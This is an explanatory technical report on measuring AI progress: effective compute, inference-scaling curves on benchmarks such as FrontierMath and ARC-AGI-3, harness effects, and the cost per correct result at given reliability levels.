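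The measured gain in training efficiency also depends on the benchmark. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, which misses much of what post-training adds. Mertens and colleagues found a gain of 7.5× on MMLU-Pro and 11× on difficult mathematics problems. Newer benchmarks often test skills such as using software tools, which developers rarely trained for in 2023, so older models look less efficient on them. Reasoning training adds to the apparent gain when testers run newer models at their highest reasoning settings, because part of the saving in training compute then comes from using more inference compute.

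Contamination, where test questions or close copies of them get into the training data, can also make newer models look more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a related check on whether developers optimise for particular tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on others, equivalent to about a doubling of compute at the average k. The difference was not statistically significant, and such a bonus would inflate the growth rate only if it were larger for newer models.

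Estimates from the same data can vary widely with the statistical method. Developers have increased compute and improved their algorithms in the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate. When the researchers estimated k from all models together, without allowing for release dates, the estimate attributed some of the algorithmic progress to compute, and the gain fell to 2.7× a year at the capability frontier. A regression on both compute and release date gave 20×.

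There may be no single multiplier for converting training compute into effective compute in a given year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the savings to frontier scale. By Tadepalli's account, they explained a 6,930× gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6× was independent of the size of the training run. If most improvements help mainly in large runs, a small developer and a frontier developer gain different amounts from the same ideas.

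For most purposes, about 3× to 10× a year is a reasonable working range for the rate at the frontier, and catch-up progress is probably faster. None of these estimates is precise enough to support a forecast that depends on whether the rate is, say, 4× or 8×.

### Efficiency and capability

Effective compute counts better algorithms as additional compute. Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that this merges two kinds of progress that affect AI research differently. In his model, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. If a single quantity could represent both, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than a leading scientist.

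He uses the distinction to study a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no increase in compute or human researchers. Sustaining this takes both efficiency and capability gains. With efficiency gains alone, tasks that still need people become the bottleneck, and with capability gains alone, developers have to spread the same compute over more tasks. Both have to improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He measures each kind of progress relative to growth in research staff and adjusts the capability ratio for how easily one task can substitute for another. Both ratios have to exceed one.

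His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so the efficiency ratio is only just above the required value of one. When he varied the inputs within their uncertainty, both ratios exceeded one in 49% of simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The more useful result is that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while the five other inputs together account for 24%.

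This rate is a weak point because it comes from the same conflicting literature. Tadepalli combines four estimates into a gain of about 2.5× a year. He gives half the weight to price declines for open models on one science benchmark and the rest to three estimates based on training compute, although his model requires inference efficiency. He also leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could slow progress even if both conditions held.

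### How much of performance compute explains

In the most direct study of this question, Mertens and colleagues find that differences in training compute explain 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro performance across all 809 models. Among models from major developers, the figure is 45%. Depending on the sample, developer-specific advantages (the "secret sauce" of the paper's title) explain 14–34% of the variation, general progress over time explains 3–10%, and differences between individual models account for the remaining 32–47%.

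Part of some developers' apparent advantage in efficiency could come from compute left out of their models' training totals. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's models use compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, a figure second only to Nvidia's. But the usual total for Microsoft's phi-4 omits the compute used to train GPT-4o, which generated some of phi-4's training data.

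The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This figure is calculated differently from the 32%, by breaking down the difference in score between two models: Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best in the dataset's first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in its last. The score rose from 30% to 85%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimate that training compute rose almost 5,000-fold, from 10²³·⁹ to 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP. At 0.79 log-odds for each tenfold increase, this would add 2.9, more than the whole improvement. General progress and OpenAI's own advantage would add another 1.0, but GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 lower than the other factors predict.

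That shortfall may mean that the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is too high. The estimate, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, relies on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai and is 8 to 36 times what Epoch AI's hardware evidence implies. With Epoch AI's range and the same slope, compute would account for about two-thirds to seven-eighths of the improvement. Starting from Llama 2 70B also exaggerates the growth in compute, because GPT-4 was already available when Llama 2 came out and had used about 26 times as much. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, training compute grew only 5 to 23 times, using Epoch AI's range.

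Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, and compute was still the largest contributor to frontier progress, but this version leaves out important closed models. The main analysis excludes reasoning models, and adding ten of them made frontier progress appear less dependent on compute.

Other evidence suggests that compute accounts for closer to half of progress. Tadepalli cites an analysis of time horizons, which measure how long a task takes skilled humans when models succeed at it 50% of the time. The analysis attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms, with a range of 31–71%, and the rest to compute. Using the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, he attributes 52% of progress to algorithms. Compute is probably the largest cause of frontier progress, but the evidence that it accounts for as much as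 80–90% is weak.

### Testing training compute as a proxy

Training compute predicts capability best when models differ enormously in size. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, and differences in method rarely make up for a gap that large. Compute also predicts capability better across years, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. On Epoch AI's scale, a tenfold increase in compute goes with a gain of 0.51 units of capability across all models, but only 0.39 within the Llama families. About a quarter of the apparent effect of compute therefore seems to come from other improvements made over the same period.

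For the same reason, a given number of training FLOP produces a more capable model each year. The least compute that any major developer used to train a model that scored 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold over the period of the study, to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The 50-fold figure overstates the saving, because Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left, and Minitron's FLOP count covers only the retraining.

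Within a single year, compute is a poor guide to the order of the leading models. These five all came out between February and August 2025:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.1–4.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.09 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.26 |
| GPT-5 | About 10²⁶ | 2.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.22 |

The correlation between the two rankings is close to zero. Five models are too few to establish much, the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and GPT-4.5 is the only one without reasoning training. Adding small models from the same months would restore a clear relationship, but training compute was a poor guide to which of that year's leading models was best.

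Among one developer's models, how well compute predicts capability depends on whether the training recipe stays the same. Compute predicts capability well within a Llama family, where it is almost the only thing that changes. Across recipes, Mertens and colleagues find that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency are 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th, even after accounting for developer and release period. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model with twice the compute of another from the same developer and period has about a 63% chance of scoring higher. The chance is 87% with ten times the compute and 99% with a hundred times. Efficiency varies more on the mathematics benchmark, where ten times the compute gives only a 79% chance.

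Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, despite using roughly a tenth of the training compute. It also generated about 60 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model.

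## How a fixed model responds to more inference compute

Long reasoning like Qwen3-30B-A3B's is one of several ways to use more inference compute with a model whose weights are fixed. An *inference-scaling curve* plots the model's performance against the inference compute allowed. Its shape depends on the model, the task and the evaluation *protocol*, which specifies the budget, the tools, the software around the model, how many answers the model may submit and what feedback it gets.

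### Ways to spend more

AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes serial compute, which extends a single attempt, from parallel compute, which runs several separate ones. The simplest form of serial compute is longer reasoning. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they write before each answer or action.

Some tasks also require the model to act, for example by running a program, reading the error message, changing a line and running the program again. Researchers call such a sequence a *trajectory*, and a larger token budget allows a longer one. These budgets reach millions of tokens, probably because the model rereads its earlier work at every step. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, 250 steps took up to about 16 million tokens, or about 64,000 per step on average, although reasoning was limited to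 16,000 tokens per call.

A long trajectory eventually outgrows the *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The software around the model can then drop the oldest text, along with anything useful in it, or have the model replace the older text with a summary, which is called *compaction*. Compaction also reduces the compute needed for each step, because the model has less to read, but the model can no longer use any detail that the summary left out.

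With repeated submission, the model submits an answer and then continues with the same task, refining that answer or trying another approach. Parallel attempts each start from scratch, so a mistake in one does not affect the others. Parallel attempts require a way to choose among the results, such as a test program, a majority vote or a reward model's scores.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

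Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in fifty. If the chance per attempt is 1%, these figures fall to 10% and 39%. The user still has to find the correct answer among the attempts.

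*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how repeated attempts affect a model's *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt per problem to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than a single attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

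The formula applies to one task at a time. If the DeepSeek model had had a 15.9% chance on every problem, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them. Even 250 attempts fell far short of that, because the model's chance was close to zero on many problems and much higher on others. Brown and colleagues therefore calculated the result for each problem and then took the average. If c of N recorded attempts at a problem are correct, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes a correct one is

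1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct attempt out of ten, a selection of five has a 50% chance of including it. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the simpler formula would give 41%, and on average this shortcut gives estimates that are too low.

Unit tests can identify a working software fix, but many mathematics problems have no such checker. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked on problems from the MATH benchmark, the share it solved at least once (its coverage) rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also used majority votes and a reward model to select answers without knowing the solutions. Over the same range of attempts, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears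 only once in a thousand attempts.

A flawed checker also limits what extra attempts can achieve. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is then correct with probability p / (p + f(1 − p)). If p and f are both 1%, this is about 50%, however many attempts are allowed. Checkers can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 problems in CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition problems, had tests that failed solutions listed as correct.

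Snell and colleagues made a broader claim for inference in the title of another 2024 paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. Both papers appeared shortly before o1.

### Reading a logarithmic cost axis

OpenAI's chart of o1's scores in the AIME mathematics competition showed accuracy rising steadily with inference compute, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord pointed out that a straight line on such a chart means that cost grows exponentially with accuracy. If every tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points, going from $1 to $10 adds the first 10 points for $9, the next 10 cost another $90, and the 10 after that another $900. OpenAI's compute axis also had no numbers, so readers could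 not work out how much any gain had cost.

Ord noted that simple repeated sampling produces similar charts. Brown and colleagues' coverage curves also look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 did better than repeated sampling but thought the published data gave little evidence of it.

A benchmark's curve can look straight even when no single task's curve is. By the repeated-sampling formula, raising the chance of success on one task from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts when p is small, so the task's curve is a fairly steep S-curve on a logarithmic axis. When a benchmark's tasks have very different values of p, their curves rise at different points, and the average rises gradually over a much wider range.

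OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored up to 88% on the original ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, while o1 had scored up to 32%. But o3 had been trained for the benchmark, and the test that scored 88% used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1 at its low setting. Each task in that test cost about $3,000, while an untrained person would do one for $3. The two models were never tested at the same cost, so Ord considered the results weak evidence of how much better o3 was. He argued that developers should test models over overlapping ranges of spending and compare the whole curves of score against cost. A new model might reach the same scores at a fraction of the cost, which moves its curve to the left. He would be more impressed by a steeper curve or one that levels off at a higher score.

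### Testing with much larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI published a comparison of this kind in June 2026. Their main experiment covered three successive models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

The study tested the models on five benchmarks. The models could run code on TerminalBench (86 tasks on a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (100 software engineering tasks) and FrontierMath (12 expert-level mathematics tasks). They had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions from many subjects) or HealthBench (100 difficult medical conversations). The study also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests. Ten models had attempted 71 short hacking challenges, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

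The budget for each attempt ranged from 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, except on the cybersecurity tests, which allowed 50 million and 100 million. In the main experiment, all models ran in the same software, which compacted the context once it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended early if another model judged that it kept submitting the same answer.

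Each model made five attempts at every task without feedback and five with feedback. Without feedback, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it was told whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. The cybersecurity tests used only a version with feedback.

To draw the curves, the researchers gave each attempt i a final score s_i, the best score of any answer submitted in it. If the attempt first reached that score after κ_i tokens, its curve is

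S_i(t) = s_i when κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

On a pass-or-fail task, an attempt's score is zero until its first correct answer and one from then on. The benchmark's curve is the average of these scores over all attempts. If 30 of 100 attempts have produced a correct answer within a million tokens, the curve is at 30% at that point.

A curve defined this way can never fall, even when extra work makes the answer worse. A model that finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one keeps full credit, but a user without a checker would not know which answer to keep. For the attempts without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also counted only the first or only the last submission. This lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, but made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss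 on some benchmarks.

To see whether a curve was still rising at the largest budget, they calculated its slope over the last doubling:

g_cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the benchmark's curve in percentage points and "cap" is the largest budget tested. Because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling corresponds to a slope of 1 point for a tenfold increase in tokens. They treated any lower slope as a sign that the curve had levelled off.

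### Gains beyond the usual budgets

For each of the five main benchmarks, the researchers compared the score at the largest budget with the score at a budget typical of published evaluations. The size of the budget increase varies greatly between benchmarks, so the last column of the table gives the gain in points per tenfold increase, calculated by dividing the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets.

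| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

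TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points came with a budget increase of only 37%, which is about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The starting budget of 7.3 million tokens was also at the top of the usual range. It corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit for a task, 3.3 hours, whereas the median limit is 15 minutes. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. According to AISI, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

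The 9-point figure for TerminalBench is still rough because it extrapolates from a short stretch of the curve. The study reports a gain of 1.26 ± 0.99 points, which becomes roughly 9 ± 7 points per tenfold increase in budget. SWE-Bench Pro's budget did not quite double, but the slope is so small that its curve was probably close to flat at the budgets compared.

FrontierMath has the steepest slope in the table, but the evidence for it is the weakest. The result is based on twelve problems, each worth more than 8 points, so the average gain equals about 1.4 more problems solved. The gain also varied widely between models, at 11.7 ± 11.0 points. The problems are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

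On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, or about 8 and 4 points per tenfold increase. The lower figure is more relevant to ordinary use, because a user with a hard question can rarely find out whether each answer is right. Even that figure is based on the best answer submitted. On FrontierMath, the gain was nearly the same with feedback (11.9 points) as without it (11.4).

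Every model's score on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack on a computer system. This fits most of the results, but the models also improved on Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools. HealthBench's flat curve could have other causes, such as missing medical knowledge or noisy scoring.

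### Why hard tasks need large budgets

On the hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with the company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, but the cost per success also depends on how many attempts fail.

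One reason for the steady rise is that longer tasks need more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each one with the time it takes a skilled person. It found a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes a model about five to ten times as many tokens. Each larger budget therefore brings another group of tasks within reach. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. In the accompanying examples, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long one takes millions, which is a steeper rise than an exponent of 1.0 allows.

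A small token budget reduces a model's measured time horizon because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated time horizons from the hacking challenges, using a success rate of 80% rather than 50%. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model finished the attack in The Last Ones, which would take a human expert around 20 hours.

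A curve can flatten because a model has reached its limit or because it has little of the task left to complete. On The Last Ones, both the oldest and the newest of the five models levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be stuck on steps it could not do, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the task's steps.

The protocol can also cause a plateau. On every main benchmark except TerminalBench, at least 92% of attempts without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, often long before its tokens ran out. With a different prompt, a fresh start or better software, the model might have made good use of the remaining tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can achieve. With best-answer scoring and feedback, though, the results can exceed what an ordinary user would get from the same software.

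### Depth, breadth and feedback

Allowing more than one submission improved results on all five main benchmarks, by 6 points on FrontierMath and up to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the improvement on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro came within the first three or four submissions, but on Humanity's Last Exam it took 12 or 13. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. It had a smaller but statistically significant effect on SWE-Bench Pro.

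McFadyen and colleagues also used the recorded attempts to compare one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the token budget. A task counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It added only 6 percentage points on TerminalBench and 3 each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

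Splitting a small token budget across several attempts could hurt performance, because each attempt had too few tokens to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short attempts beat one long attempt only when the total budget was above roughly 23 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the threshold was about 219,000. Newer models tended to benefit less from splitting. At the largest budget on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts than with one.

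These comparisons assume that the user can recognise the successful attempt. Scoring errors can also make splitting look better than it is. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grading model accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, so grading errors can't explain the 19-point gain.

The 28-point gain on HealthBench is more doubtful, because part of it may come from lucky grading. An answer passed in this comparison if it scored at least 0.38, and the grader's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out. That is true of an average, but this measure counts the best of ten attempts. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, an answer that deserved 0.2 would pass about 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time. The errors tend to occur on the same questions, so the actual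 inflation is smaller.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues divided the newer models' gains at large budgets into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens needed to solve a task within reach, and *reliability* is how often attempts at such tasks succeed. They estimated how each changed with a model's release date, for tasks of average difficulty. Converted to differences between the oldest and newest models tested on each benchmark, the estimates are:

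| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | No clear change | +61 |
| Hacking challenges | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | No clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Reach increased on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. On the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach increased mostly on harder tasks. This can hide gains in efficiency, because when a model solves harder tasks, its average includes successes that took more tokens. When the researchers considered only the tasks that every model could solve, the efficiency results were broadly similar. On the hacking challenges, the newest model then used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest, compared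 with 75% without that restriction.

In Ord's terms, the newer models' curves mostly reach a higher level, and on several benchmarks they also begin to rise at a smaller budget. The curves are also steeper on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. These results are averages, however, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

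### Changing the software around the model

McFadyen and colleagues used the same software for all their main tests, so they could not show how much different software would have changed the scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an extreme example of the effect software can have on scores. It was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, where scores compare the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

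ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each reasoning setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
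| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the effort setting did. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, its best result there, and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. Its best score in the Provider Adapter harness was 99.9%, at a lower effort setting. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

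Astra also used 49% fewer tokens in the higher-scoring Provider Adapter harness, counting only the combinations of game and effort setting that it solved in both harnesses. In both harnesses, the maximum effort setting was the cheapest to run, probably because more thought before each action meant fewer wasted actions. The effort setting was therefore a poor guide to total spending.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about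 a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Comparisons that mix the two can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%, so the increase on the same harness was about eightfold rather than nearly thirteenfold.

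## What a task costs at a fixed level of reliability

Token budgets and effort settings determine what a single attempt costs. A user who needs finished work also pays for failed attempts, for someone to check the results and, sometimes, for undetected errors. The price of an attempt can therefore be a poor guide to the price of a correct result, as with the invented models Alder and Birch.

### Cost per success

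*Cost per success*, the expected spending to obtain one correct result, is the average cost of an attempt, c, divided by its chance of success, p:

c/p.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure for language models. Like the comparison of Alder and Birch, the measure assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, p, and that checking is free and always correct. If p is zero, the cost is infinite, because no number of attempts will succeed.

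Erol and colleagues keep the cost finite by treating a human expert as another way to get the answer and counting whichever option is cheaper for each problem. In their tests of models released up to early 2025, two-digit addition cost about 400 times as much with o1 as with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, though both could do it. On AIME 2024 problems, with the expert as the alternative, the average cost was $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with the small model. Taking a majority vote or asking a model to revise its answer rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra spending.

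### Two models that both score 50%

Suppose an attempt costs $2 and has a 50% chance of success on every task. A success then costs $4 on average. A user who wants 95% reliability has to allow for five attempts, because four give a 93.8% chance of at least one success and five give 96.9%. The budget is therefore $10 per task, but average spending is $3.88 because most tasks need only one or two attempts. Dividing $3.88 by 96.9% gives the same $4 per success. Under these assumptions, higher reliability requires a larger budget but doesn't change the cost per success.

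Suppose another model, also at $2 an attempt, always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half. Its average score is also 50%, and with one attempt per task its cost per success is also $4. But more attempts won't raise its score to 95%. A user who allows up to five attempts per task spends $2 on each task the model can do and $10 on each task it can't, or $6 on average. The success rate is still 50%, so the cost per success triples to $12.

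Real models fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person 1.5 to 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could therefore raise its success rate to about two-thirds, well short of 95%. At $2 an attempt, with a 50% chance of success on the mixed tasks and a limit of five attempts per task, the average cost per success would be about $8.

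The limit of two-thirds is approximate, because METR usually makes only six attempts at each task. A model with a 10% chance of success on a task would fail all six attempts 53% of the time, so some tasks that look impossible may only be difficult.

A model that can predict its own failures saves its user money. If the model that always fails on half the tasks declined them immediately and at no cost, each success would cost $2 and every answer it gave would be correct, but it would still complete only half the tasks. For this reason, METR (2026) says in a note on capability measures that evaluations of models that may decline tasks need to report both how often the models' answers are correct and how many tasks they answer.

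### Checking the work

If someone has to check every attempt and each check costs v, the cost per success becomes (c + v)/p. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had AI agents attempt a few real issues from METR's own software and timed the people who reviewed the results. Outside contractors took an average of eight minutes per attempt, and the software's maintainers took 3.5 minutes. Elsewhere, they value an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, so a 3.5-minute review costs $8.38. If every attempt needs such a review, a success from the model with a 50% chance on every task costs $20.76 instead of $4, and the reviewer's time accounts for about four-fifths of the higher figure.

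Expensive checking makes reliable models more attractive. When checking is free, a model that costs $6 an attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs $6.67 per success, which is more than the $2 model costs per success. If each attempt needs an $8.38 review, the $6 model costs $15.98 per success, 23% less than the $2 model.

Reviewers also miss errors. If the reviewer, like the flawed checker in the previous section, accepts a fraction f of wrong results, and each one accepted eventually costs L, the full cost per success is

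(c + v + f(1 − p)L)/p.

If the reviewer misses 5% of wrong results and each missed one costs $1,000, a success costs about $71 with the $2 model and $22 with the $6 model. About 4.8% of the accepted results from the $2 model are wrong, compared with 0.6% from the $6 model.

METR points out that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. One alternative scale expresses reliability p in "nines", calculated as −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% is 1 and 99% is 2. Each tenfold reduction in the error rate adds 1.

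Many users would rather hand a failed task to a person than keep retrying. If the person's work costs H, the expected cost of one attempt, a review and a human replacement when needed is

c + v + (1 − p)H.

For a one-hour task at $143.61 an hour, using the $2 model with a 50% success rate reduces the total cost to about $82, a saving of 43%. Because the model makes only one attempt, this figure is the same whether it has a 50% chance on every task or always fails on half of them. The model saves money whenever its success rate p is greater than (c + v)/H, where c is the cost of the attempt, v is the cost of reviewing it and H is the cost of having a person do the task. This threshold is 7% for the one-hour task and 43% for a ten-minute task that needs the same review. According to METR, GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work, has similar speed and cost measures, which combine a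 model's success rate with the time and cost of generating, reviewing and redoing the work.

### The time horizon

Comparing costs across tasks requires a measure of task size, and METR uses the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. This length is in human time, and METR notes that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

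To measure it, Kwa and colleagues first had professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. AI agents then made about eight attempts at each task, and the researchers marked each attempt as a success or failure. For tasks with a graded score, an agent had to match a human-level result to succeed. Finally, the researchers fitted an S-curve to each agent's results:

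p(t) = σ(β(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)).

Here t is the task's length, h₅₀ is the 50% horizon and σ is the S-shaped function used in the Epoch Capabilities Index. When t equals h₅₀, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. The slope β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, β would be about 1.44 times as large.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, h₈₀. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or ln 4, so

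β(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ h₈₀) = ln 4,

which rearranges to

h₈₀ = h₅₀ · 2^(−ln 4/β).

The two horizons are closer together when the curve is steeper. For most of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a β between about 0.54 and 0.69.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a much flatter curve. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on its original set of tasks. The ratio is 10.7, or about 3.4 doublings, so β is about 0.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon but a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes, so which model was ahead depended on the reliability required.

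The estimate for Opus 4.5 at 50% was very uncertain, partly because the original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) has since expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take at least eight hours.

### How far the curve can be trusted

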